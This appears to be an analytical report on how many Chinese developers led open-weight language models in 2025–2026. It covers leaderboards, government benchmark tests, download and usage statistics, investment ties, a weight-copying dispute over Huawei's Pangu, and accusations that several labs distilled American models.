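Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max, which interprets images, should not be among the 22 open releases that Meinhardt and colleagues listed. Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision software, states that the model's weights are closed and that customers can use it only through a hosted API. Alibaba Cloud also separates its commercial Qwen models, whose sizes it keeps secret, from the open-source versions. The correct count is therefore 21 releases, but the number of developers stays at five because Alibaba has seven other releases above gpt-oss-120b.

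Closed models matter more to the claim that four Chinese developers (Z.ai, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Baidu) tied for first place overall. Baidu's entry was almost certainly ERNIE-5.0-Preview-1022, which Cherry Studio's copy labels proprietary. Aigazine reported that the model entered the ranking with 1432 points from 2,132 votes and a margin of 13 points. By February it had more than twice as many votes, and its score had dropped to 1418.

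Alibaba's place in the tie also seems to have come from a closed model, probably Qwen3-Max. In the brief's table, only GLM-4.6 and K2 Thinking have rank 1, while Alibaba's best open model has rank 2. Z.ai and Moonshot AI are therefore the only developers in the world with a downloadable model tied for first.

### Can developers game Arena?

Meinhardt and colleagues warned that developers can game leaderboards such as Arena, and linked to spring 2025 research from the Canadian AI company Cohere. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Mark Zuckerberg later acknowledged the effect of tuning for votes, saying in a podcast interview quoted by Willison that the version Meta released had no such tuning, "so it's further down".

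Privately testing several versions of a model can raise its score even if the versions are equally good. If a developer tests ten versions and each score has a margin of error of 13 points, like Baidu's, the standard error is about 6.6 points, and the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 10 points too high (1.54 × 6.6). New votes after the release correct that error, but they don't remove the advantage of a model trained to please voters, which can be much larger, as Llama 4 showed.

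An error of 10 points could easily reorder the five Chinese developers, but it could not by itself account for their leads of 52 to 74 points over OpenAI. A bigger doubt is whether votes are the right measure, since gpt-oss-120b does far better on tests with correct answers than with voters.

### Two or three developers on the Intelligence Index

Sorting the brief's table by the Intelligence Index moves gpt-oss-120b from 24th place to fourth. It scores 59, behind only K2 Thinking (66) and two reasoning versions of Alibaba's largest general Qwen3 model (62 each). DeepSeek trails it by one point and Z.ai by three. Mistral Large 3, joint second by rank on Arena, falls to last place with 40.

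Reasoning explains much of the change. The three Chinese models that stay ahead all reason at length before they answer, as does gpt-oss-120b. Meituan's LongCat-Flash and Mistral Large 3 answer directly, which lowers their ratings from voters slightly but lowers their scores on hard mathematics or science a great deal.

Williams's scores from 15 December also put two Chinese developers above OpenAI, but not the same two. DeepSeek passes because his list includes V3.2, which scored 66. Alibaba's July model no longer passes because Williams gave it 57, five points less than the brief did. DeepSeek's May update of R1 is also five points lower in his list, while GLM-4.6 has the same score in both and K2 Thinking differs by one point.

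The brief may therefore combine scores from two versions of the index. Its note describes an index of ten tests, but OpenLM, the source of the table, has described an index of eight tests. If OpenLM kept old scores for older models and added new ones for recent releases, the column compares results from different sets of tests. Williams's scores seem safer to use, and they put Alibaba's best open model behind OpenAI's. But his score of 61 for gpt-oss-120b is for its highest reasoning setting. At the lowest setting it scored 48, below all the leading Chinese models.

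Another weakness of the re-sorted table is that it can include only models that Arena's voters had already put in the top 25. MiniMax is the clearest omission. Its M2 ranked first among open models on the index in late October, when gpt-oss-120b had been available for almost three months, so M2 must have scored at least as high as gpt-oss-120b then. Counting MiniMax would bring the number of Chinese developers that pass on the December scores to three. Other developers outside the Arena table could have passed too, but there is good evidence only for MiniMax.

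The count is also three on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek were all about five points ahead of gpt-oss-120b and within a point of one another. Epoch AI had no overall score for GLM-4.5 or GLM-4.6, so the index doesn't show whether Z.ai would pass. The uncertainty is considerable, since gpt-oss-120b's range of 135.2 to 143.1 slightly overlaps the range of 142.8 to 147.0 for Moonshot AI's K2 Thinking, and overlaps the ranges for the Alibaba and DeepSeek models by more.

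### The US government's tests

The scoreboards disagree about how DeepSeek compares with OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss, but one independent body has tested both. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Department of Commerce, published an evaluation comparing DeepSeek's R1, R1's May update and V3.1 with gpt-oss and the closed American models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4. The AI Action Plan had asked CAISI to evaluate Chinese models.

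CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, including SWE-bench Verified and several mathematics contests that Tom's Hardware listed. CAISI built others privately with universities and government agencies, so developers can't have trained on those questions. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the testers ran the weights locally instead of using the companies' APIs. That suits a comparison of open models, since anyone who downloads the weights gets the same model. CAISI can't have tested GPT-5 or Opus 4 this way, because their weights aren't public.

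The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. One American model did about as well as V3.1 and cost 35 per cent less on average, so Chinese models are not always cheaper to use.

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind". He was comparing it with closed models, and the results look quite different against the American open one. CAISI tested K2 Thinking in November and published its scores on 12 December beside the earlier ones (CAISI's figures are percentages of tasks solved):

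| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | gpt-oss | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 50.5 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 40.0 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 73.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 56.2 | 54.8 | 42.6 | 63.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.3 | 89.0 | 85.5 | 89.8 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 83.2 | 82.2 | 77.7 | 87.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 83.8 | 79.3 | 71.2 | 86.9 |
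| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1 | 86.2 | 82.3 | 91.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 84.3 | 77.6 | 72.9 | 91.9 |

K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on seven of the eight tests. V3.1 beat it on six, losing only on cybersecurity, even though V3.1 was slightly behind gpt-oss-120b on both indices. The reasoning setting may partly explain this discrepancy. OpenAI had reported that gpt-oss scored 92.5 per cent on AIME 2025 at high effort and 80.0 at medium, and CAISI's 72.9 on similar mathematics is closer to the medium score. When models are this close, the choice of tests and settings can change which one ranks higher.

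K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on only one test and was far behind on cybersecurity. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release and wrote that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier. CAISI did not say how many, and its capability tests covered only two Chinese developers.

The results also provide a check on developers' self-reported scores. On SWE-bench Verified, Moonshot had reported 71.3 per cent for K2 Thinking and DeepSeek 66.0 for V3.1, which is 15 and 11 points more than CAISI measured. OpenAI's published scores were also higher than CAISI's, by 20 points for gpt-oss-120b (62.4) and 12 points for GPT-5 (74.9). Developers choose the agent program that suits their model, while CAISI has to compare many models in the same way. The Chinese companies therefore don't appear to have exaggerated more than OpenAI did, but comparing one developer's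 self-reported score with another's independently measured score will mislead, whichever developer's score is self-reported.

### The tier lists and the brief's 13 names

Only the Interconnects lists, among these measures, cover nearly the whole field. In August 2025, Interconnects placed DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team "at the frontier", with Moonshot AI and Z.ai as close competitors. Six more entries were "noteworthy", four were "on the rise" and five were honorable mentions. The December list covers developers worldwide and adds a tier for specialists, which have trained few models or focus on one niche.

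Here are the 13 organisations that Stanford named, with their tiers in both lists.

| Organisation | August 2025 | December 2025 | In the brief's Arena table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Frontier | Frontier | Yes |
| Alibaba | Frontier | Frontier | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Close competitor | Frontier | Yes |
| Z.ai | Close competitor | Close competitor | Yes |
| MiniMax | Noteworthy | Close competitor | No |
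| StepFun | Noteworthy | Noteworthy | No |
| Tencent | Noteworthy | Noteworthy | No |
| Baidu | On the rise | On the rise | No |
| ByteDance | On the rise | On the rise | No |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Honorable mention | Honorable mention | No |
| Huawei | Honorable mention | Honorable mention | No |
| Baichuan | Not ranked | Not ranked | No |
| 01.AI | Not ranked | Not ranked | No |

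Only five of the 13 were in the top two tiers by December. The Beijing Academy was best known for embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search it, and these don't compete with chatbots or agents. Baichuan had once been a pioneer, and its 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 is the first in Epoch AI's record of leading Chinese models, but it had since turned to medical models. 01.AI had turned to business software that relied largely on DeepSeek's models. By late 2025, the phrase "AI tigers" covered three of the strongest open developers in the world and two companies that had mostly stopped competing with them.

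The top of the Chinese field grew from four developers to five between the lists. The top three tiers had nine Chinese developers both times, excluding Skywork, which is Singaporean. Ant Group and Meituan joined them, while Xiaohongshu and the teams linked to the Shanghai AI Laboratory moved down. Xiaohongshu's move is weak evidence about the quality of its work, because the specialist tier didn't exist in August.

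The first four of the six tiers in December contain only 11 Chinese developers, including Xiaohongshu and Xiaomi as specialists, so a count of a dozen has to draw on the fifth tier, "on the rise". In August, Interconnects had described that group as companies just starting with open models or organisations that work more like academic researchers. A dozen is thus a reasonable count of the Chinese developers worth following, but too high for those at the front. Xiaomi might have placed higher if the list had come out a few days later, because it released MiMo-V2-Flash two days after publication.

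The American field looks much larger on this list than on Arena, with 13 developers, but ten of them are below the third tier. OpenAI is among the specialists, a tier below IBM, despite having the strongest American open model. This makes sense because the list ranks what developers contribute, and OpenAI had released only a few open language models all year while IBM had released many. A low tier is therefore weak evidence that a developer's best model is bad. Brand and Lambert thought many of the noteworthy developers could move up by training larger versions of their existing models.

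Lambert had a stake in the ranking. He worked at Ai2, which the December list ranks as a specialist, and evidence of Chinese strength helped his campaign for American open models. Ai2's modest place shows no sign of favoritism. Arena's votes agree with Brand and Lambert on four of their top five Chinese developers, and MiniMax's result on the Intelligence Index supports its inclusion as the fifth.

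### How far behind the closed frontier?

Outscoring gpt-oss-120b is a much easier test than matching the best model from anywhere, which is what The Decoder's summary claimed for a dozen developers. Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average addresses the harder test. Its researchers calculated the lag from the Capabilities Index as follows:

1. They listed every model that had the highest score in its own country when it came out, whether open or closed. They dropped the first model from each country, since neither was likely to have been at the true frontier.
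2. For each day since 2023, they took the score of the best Chinese model available.
3. They looked for the last date when the leading American model was no better than that, treating scores within one point as equal.
4. They counted the time from that date to the day in question, and averaged the results.

The gap was widest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model overtook GPT-4. By the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April. The closed Qwen3-Max and the open July Qwen3 tied for the best Chinese score at 145.3, compared with 146.8 for o3 and 154.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. By this method, the lag was about seven and a half months on 4 December, the date of the brief's Arena table.

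The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open models were six to ten months behind the frontier for most of 2025, according to NDTV, and that the gap was shorter in 2026. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models from any country had trailed the best models overall by three months on average. This average may be lower because it includes periods when American open models such as Llama were ahead of the Chinese ones.

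By December 2025, American open models were further behind the frontier than the leading models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. OpenAI's closed o3-mini, released on 31 January, scored 141.0, more than a point above gpt-oss-120b, the best American open model. By Epoch AI's method, the best American open model was therefore at least ten months behind the best American closed one on 4 December.

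## How use was spread across developers, August 2025 to spring 2026

In December 2025, up to five Chinese developers had open models that outscored the best American one, but people did not use them equally. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for about 82 per cent of downloads of Chinese language models, and DeepSeek for most of the rest. Use was more evenly spread on the model marketplace OpenRouter, though two developers still dominated there.

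Nobody has a complete count of how much each developer's open models are used, because people can run them on their own machines without telling anyone. Researchers rely on partial measures, mainly counts of downloads, derivative models, tokens processed by hosting services and mentions in scientific papers. Which developer ranks first depends on the measure used.

### Two ways to count downloads

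Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's internal logs to study 851,000 models of every kind, including image generators and the embedding models used in search. The researchers, from MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere, tried to remove downloads that didn't reflect real interest:

1. They counted no more than one download per user per day.
2. They dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total.
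3. For recent trends, they counted only downloads in a model's first year. Automated software keeps fetching some old models that hardly anyone uses. The program vLLM, for example, downloaded a small Meta model called OPT-125M whenever it ran certain tests.

For models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers received 17.1 per cent of downloads and American ones 15.8 per cent. Individual users and online groups received more than half. DeepSeek received 9.6 per cent of all downloads and Qwen 4.6 per cent, so the two made up 83 per cent of the Chinese share.

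Those figures understate the use of Chinese models. An account run by the community around LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, received 16.4 per cent of downloads. It publishes compressed copies of other developers' models, and downloads of those copies count toward the account's share, not the original developer's.

Another table from the same project, reproduced in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, gives China 44.2 per cent of downloads in 2025 and the United States 27.9 per cent. The two tables cover different periods, but most of the difference between their figures probably comes from the use of public download counts, which include repeated downloads by the same user.

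For *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand tracked a narrower set of about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT, excluding image generators and embedding models. They used Hugging Face's ordinary counts, a looser measure in which any request for a model's files is a download. For the period before July 2025, they had figures for only six large developers. After that, they recorded the counts for every model daily. Their totals may therefore miss some early downloads of smaller Chinese companies' models.

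The table gives cumulative figures for about March 2026. DeepSeek's figure is from January, so its share is a minimum. The figures for OpenAI, Nvidia, Ai2 and IBM start in summer 2025. The two "other" rows show the remainder of each national total.

| Developer | Downloads (millions) | Share of national total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **All Chinese developers** | **1,150** | |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 942 | 82% |
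| DeepSeek | at least 128 | at least 11% |
| Other Chinese developers | at most 80 | at most 7% |
| **All American developers** | **723** | |
| Meta (Llama) | 476 | 66% |
| OpenAI | 79 | 11% |
| Nvidia | 31 | 4% |
| Ai2 | 15 | 2% |
| IBM | 9 | 1% |
| Google, Microsoft and others | about 114 | 16% |

China's lead over the United States in downloads grew from 23 million in August 2025 to 428 million in March 2026. That lead depended on one company, Alibaba. Without its Qwen models, the Chinese total would have been 208 million, less than a third of the American total. The American total also depended heavily on one company, Meta, which had largely stopped updating its models.

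Other Chinese companies were also releasing more models. Hugging Face (2026) reported that Baidu went from no releases on the site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and that ByteDance and Tencent each released eight to nine times as many as before. Few of these releases attracted many downloads. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* that adoption of models from newer developers such as Z.ai, Moonshot AI and MiniMax tended to look like "a rounding error".

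Derivative models were even more concentrated. Lambert and Brand counted only derivatives with more than five downloads and left out copies that had only been converted to another file format. In February 2026 Chinese models were the base for 70 per cent of new derivatives. Qwen accounted for 69 per cent, and all the other Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, for about 1 per cent.

### The effective number of developers

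Economists often summarise concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding up the squares. One divided by that sum gives an effective number of companies:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … )

If five developers each have 20 per cent of use, N = 1 / (5 × 0.04) = 5. If one has 80 per cent and the other four have 5 per cent each, N = 1 / (0.64 + 0.01), or about 1.5. Use is then about as concentrated as it would be with one and a half equal developers.

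In the ATOM data, Qwen's share of Chinese downloads is 942 / 1,150 = 0.819, which squares to 0.671. DeepSeek's share is approximate. Its January level of 0.111 would add 0.012, so N would be 1 / 0.683 = 1.46 if the remaining downloads were spread thinly. If DeepSeek had all the downloads that didn't go to Qwen, N would be 1.42. The missing figures therefore make little difference, because Qwen's share alone keeps N below 1.5.

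The American figure is between 2.1 and 2.2, depending on how the table's last row is split among developers. By this measure, American downloads were slightly less concentrated than Chinese ones, although far more Chinese than American developers had models near the open frontier.

### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter records how much text each model processes, which is a closer measure of use than downloads. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through the service. They work at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, so they have a stake in the findings. From November 2024 to November 2025, DeepSeek's models processed 14.37 trillion tokens and Alibaba's 5.59 trillion. MiniMax, Z.ai and Moonshot AI had about 1 trillion each, even though each was popular for only part of the year. Among American developers,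 Meta had 3.96 trillion, OpenAI 1.65 trillion for its open models and Google 0.82 trillion.

Use became more evenly spread across developers during this period. According to Lambert and Brand, DeepSeek's share of open-model tokens fell from a peak of 75.6 per cent in June 2025 to 31.1 per cent in January 2026. Xiaomi was second that January with 27.2 per cent, and Chinese models together had 72.7 per cent. Aubakirova and colleagues had concluded that no single open model still held more than about a quarter of the tokens. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash passed that level within weeks of its release, but Lambert and Brand count only the ten most used open models each month, which makes each share larger than it would be among all open models.

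Xiaomi's result is weak evidence of lasting use. Chinese developers often give free access to a new model for a limited time, and engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face.

Researchers also disagree about whether OpenRouter is representative. Aubakirova and colleagues believe it is, because of its size and worldwide customers. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use its data because its users and choice of models are limited, and because it attracts people looking for models they can't get through another API. That criticism seems particularly relevant to Alibaba, because OpenRouter's data leaves out customers who use Qwen through Alibaba's own cloud and the many others who run small Qwen models on their own computers.

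Token counts also overstate the commercial importance of open models, because these models are cheap. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) puts their share of spending on OpenRouter at about 15 per cent, roughly a third of their share of tokens.

### Which models scientists use

Scientific papers offer a check on model use that automated downloads can't distort. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched the full text of 21 million articles for the names of language models. Software trained on labelled passages then separated actual use of a model from mere mentions, and removed statements about using a chatbot to help write the paper. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

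The most useful ones for this question are those that used a single model family, because their authors had to choose. In the first half of 2026 there were 16,125 such papers, and 44.0 per cent of them used an open-weight family:

| Model family | Share of single-family papers, 2026 | Share of papers using several families, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama (Meta) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
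| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma (Google) | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 0.1% | 4.8% |

Moonshot AI had one of the strongest open models in the world, but only 19 of the 16,125 papers relied on it alone. Researchers were much more willing to include Kimi or DeepSeek in a comparison than to build a study around either. Publication delays explain some of this, and Dunivin expects use of gpt-oss and newer Kimi models to rise.

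Among the single-family papers that used a Chinese open model, 83 per cent used Qwen, almost the same as its share of downloads of Chinese models, so automated downloads can't be the main reason for Qwen's lead. But scientists are not typical users, and their choices depended on where they worked. After adjusting for date and research field, Dunivin estimated that 37.1 per cent of papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open model, against 9.2 per cent of papers with no visible link to China.

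The next table gives the effective number for each of these measures. The ranges cover different ways of dividing the share that the sources don't assign to a named developer.

| Measure | Largest Chinese developer and its share of the Chinese total | Effective number of Chinese developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downloads of all kinds of model, year to August 2025 | DeepSeek, 56% | 2.4 to 2.6 |
| Downloads of language models, cumulative to March 2026 | Alibaba, 82% | 1.4 to 1.5 |
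| OpenRouter tokens, November 2024 to November 2025 | DeepSeek, 62% | about 2.3 |
| OpenRouter tokens, January 2026 | DeepSeek, 43% | 2.8 to 3.1 |
| Single-family scientific papers, January to June 2026 | Alibaba, 83% | about 1.4 |

The available usage data show a similar balance between countries but not between developers, so Lambert and Brand's argument that the data are strongly correlated and similarly distributed holds only for countries. Alibaba was far ahead in language-model downloads and in scientific papers, while DeepSeek led on OpenRouter and in the earlier count of downloads of all model types. The highest effective number of developers on any of these measures is only about three.

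### Why downloads mislead

Small models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, accounted for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all tracked models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

Many of these downloads are automatic. Programmers set up software that fetches a model, usually a small one, each time it runs a test. By 23 May 2026, one two-billion-parameter Qwen model that interprets images had 206.8 million downloads, more than all of DeepSeek's models combined had in January, but it probably didn't have more users than DeepSeek.

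Download counts for large models can also be strange. Lambert and Brand list 648,000 downloads for DeepSeek V3.2 in its first 90 days, which ended around the start of March, and 16 million by 23 May. The model was no longer new, so this 25-fold rise in under three months probably reflects automated downloads or a difference in counting.

Other problems make the counts too low. A company can download a model once and serve any number of customers from a private copy, as cloud providers do. People also get models from other sites, such as ModelScope. Private copies probably hide more of the use of large models than of small ones, because most people rent access to large models instead of running them at home. The download figures therefore probably exaggerate Alibaba's lead over DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

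Alibaba reported higher totals for Qwen than Hugging Face did. In August 2026 Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads in six months, according to Rai (2026) in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Hugging Face had counted 2.045 billion for 2026 so far, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам*. Alibaba also claimed over 300,000 derivatives, while Hugging Face's report, quoted by Constellation Research, gave 151,448. Even on Hugging Face's lower figures, Qwen was well ahead of Google, which had 418 million downloads in 2026, and Meta, which had 227 million.

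### Adoption of large models

Qwen's lead disappears among the largest models. DeepSeek had 47 per cent of tracked downloads of models with more than 250 billion parameters, mostly because of V3 and R1.

To compare models of different sizes and ages more fairly, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric. They sort models into seven size classes and compare each one with popular models from its class at the same number of days after release:

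score = the model's downloads / downloads of the tenth-placed model in its class at the same age

A score above 1 means the model is on course to be among the ten most downloaded of its size. *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)* (Lambert, 2026) describes an earlier version that divided by the median of the top ten instead. That is a higher bar, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

Here are some results from the later version, 90 days after release unless marked otherwise.

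| Model | Size class (billions of parameters) | Downloads | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 100–250 | 10.3 million | 21.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia), 60 days | 100–250 | 5.2 million | 11.0 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 100–250 | 372,000 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | over 250 | 10.4 million | 9.6 |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | over 250 | 8.1 million | 7.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | over 250 | 1.1 million | 1.0 |
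| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | over 250 | 685,000 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | over 250 | 648,000 | 0.6 |

The two American models did very well even though several Chinese models outscored gpt-oss-120b in tests. Both are small, which makes them much cheaper to run than a trillion-parameter model, and some organisations refuse to use Chinese models.

But their size class inflates their scores. At 90 days, the tenth-placed model in their class had only about 475,000 downloads, compared with 1.1 million in the class above. Kimi K2.5 had slightly more downloads than gpt-oss-120b at the same age, yet its score is less than half as high. Measured against the class above, gpt-oss-120b would score about 9.4, almost the same as Kimi K2.5.

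Downloads of Moonshot AI's and Z.ai's models also rose sharply in one generation. Kimi K2.5 had more than nine times as many downloads after 90 days as K2 Thinking, and GLM-5 had nearly 12 times as many as GLM-4.7. Automated downloads may account for part of the increase, but by spring 2026 DeepSeek was no longer the only Chinese developer whose largest models had millions of downloads.

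## How far the Chinese developers depend on one another and on American models

The December 2025 counts treat every Chinese developer as a separate competitor, but many of them share investors, designs or sources of training data. For example, Alibaba had bought about a third of Moonshot AI. By September 2026, Anthropic and the US government had accused the five strongest open developers of training on American models' answers. Each of the five still trained its own base models, so the case for counting them as one competitor is weaker than these ties suggest.

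### Shared investors

Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36 per cent of Moonshot AI, one of its closest rivals in open models. Tencent bought a smaller stake the same year. Both had invested in Z.ai by the end of 2023, as had Ant Group, Meituan and Xiaomi, which all later released large models of their own. Alibaba and Tencent also invested in MiniMax, and Tencent invested in StepFun. Alibaba is more closely tied to Ant Group, since it owns about a third of it and the two companies grew out of the same business.

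DeepSeek was the exception among the leaders. The hedge fund High-Flyer had financed it, and neither Alibaba nor Tencent had a stake in 2025. That may have changed, because Nathan Lambert told Shao in a May 2026 interview, *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, that DeepSeek was raising money.

These are minority stakes, and the companies act as separate businesses. Moonshot trained K2 with its own optimiser and sells access to the model in competition with Alibaba's cloud. Lambert, who visited most of the leading labs that spring, thought the start-ups could keep up for another year if they pooled their computing power, but didn't expect them to. Even Ant and Alibaba seemed to him to have different aims. Ant builds models mainly for its own products, while Alibaba wants its models to bring customers to its cloud.

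### Models built on Qwen, and the Pangu dispute

Building on another developer's weights is a closer form of dependence. Skywork made several of its 2025 reasoning models by training Qwen models further. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternVL models, which interpret images, join a vision network to an existing language model. The April 2025 versions mostly used Qwen2.5 as the language model, and the August versions mostly used Qwen3, although one used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Both developers disclosed which models they had used, and the licences allowed them to build on those models.

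Huawei denied doing the same. In early July 2025, days after the company released Pangu Pro MoE, an anonymous group called HonestAGI argued in an analysis on GitHub that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely the weights varied within each attention layer, then compared how that spread changed from the first layer to the last in the two models. The patterns had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. HonestAGI argued that further training changes individual weights but mostly preserves this pattern. Critics also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Pangu's published code.

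Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied that it had not trained Pangu from another company's model and had designed it for Huawei's own Ascend chips. It said some of the code came from open-source projects and that it had kept their copyright notices as the licences required. Members of the team also objected that HonestAGI's method gave correlations above 0.8 for other pairs of models. An anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu then alleged that colleagues had reused Qwen's weights, but nobody has confirmed the writer's identity.

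The copyright notice shows only that Huawei reused code. The correlation is more suspicious, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how often separately trained models look this similar. Huawei did not publish copies of Pangu from early in its training, which could have settled the question. The answer hardly affects a count of leading developers, because Pangu was not among the leading open models.

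### Shared methods and data

Nearly all the Chinese labs drew on DeepSeek's published work, including Moonshot for K2 and Meituan for LongCat-Flash. Shao suggested to Lambert that DeepSeek was becoming a base layer for the whole Chinese field. Lambert disagreed, because the other labs were testing DeepSeek's ideas rather than taking its base model and doing only the later stages of training themselves. They told him that some of these ideas did not improve their models. One lab's main training run had taken so long that Lambert wondered whether the company would have survived a failure.

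Even with access to published methods, MiniMax and Z.ai used much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). American labs can also read DeepSeek's papers and use the ideas in them to save computation.

Some of the training data came from the same American suppliers. A researcher in Beijing told Shao that American labs often pay for exclusive use of a specialised dataset. Chinese labs wait two or three months for the exclusivity to end, then buy the same data for a tenth or a twentieth of the price. This is one person's account, but it would explain part of the delay between American and Chinese models.

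Some American companies also depend on Chinese models. Cursor, an American maker of programming software, adopted one of Moonshot's Kimi models. Nvidia used Qwen3 to prepare training data for Nemotron. Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (2026) that the American start-up Thinking Machines relied on Chinese models for the initial examples a model needs before reinforcement learning.

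Thompson blamed the closed American labs' terms of service for American open developers' reliance on Chinese models. The terms forbid customers to train competing models on the labs' output. American open developers obey them, so they train on output from Chinese models, which may themselves have been trained on output from Claude or GPT. If a company that borrows from a foreign model doesn't count as a separate developer, the American field shrinks too.

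### The distillation accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it wrote that the labs had gone through resellers. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000, less than 1 per cent of the total.

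Anthropic attributed the traffic by matching network addresses, payment methods and details attached to the requests, and other companies confirmed some of the findings. Anthropic wrote that it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and that details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic described this evidence but didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

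OpenAI had made similar complaints since early 2025, when it said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that OpenAI complained again in February 2026, as did Google. DeepSeek had acknowledged only that ordinary web pages in V3's training data contained text from OpenAI's models.

In June Anthropic also accused Alibaba, telling US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). The figures had grown again by September in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which also named Z.ai, Xiaomi and SenseTime. The last column of the table divides each September figure by the length of the period it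 covers, because the periods differ so much.

| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September figure | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
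| Z.ai | not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | | |
| SenseTime | not named | no figure | | |

Alibaba sent by far the most requests in total, but DeepSeek was sending them at about half Alibaba's rate. Some of the traffic may be hard to attribute to one developer, since Anthropic found that accounts in one of Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. SenseTime bought recorded conversations with Claude from data vendors, so several labs could have trained on the same conversations.

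Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as their own. It said Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If this is right, tests run through either company's service could sometimes have measured Claude instead of the company's model. Tests of downloaded weights, such as CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models, would not have this problem.

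On 8 September three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), went further in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai, and described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1, so DeepSeek could have used those only for later updates. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released under a licence that lets anyone use it. The accusations could still be true, but both points make the advisory poor evidence about how DeepSeek first caught up.

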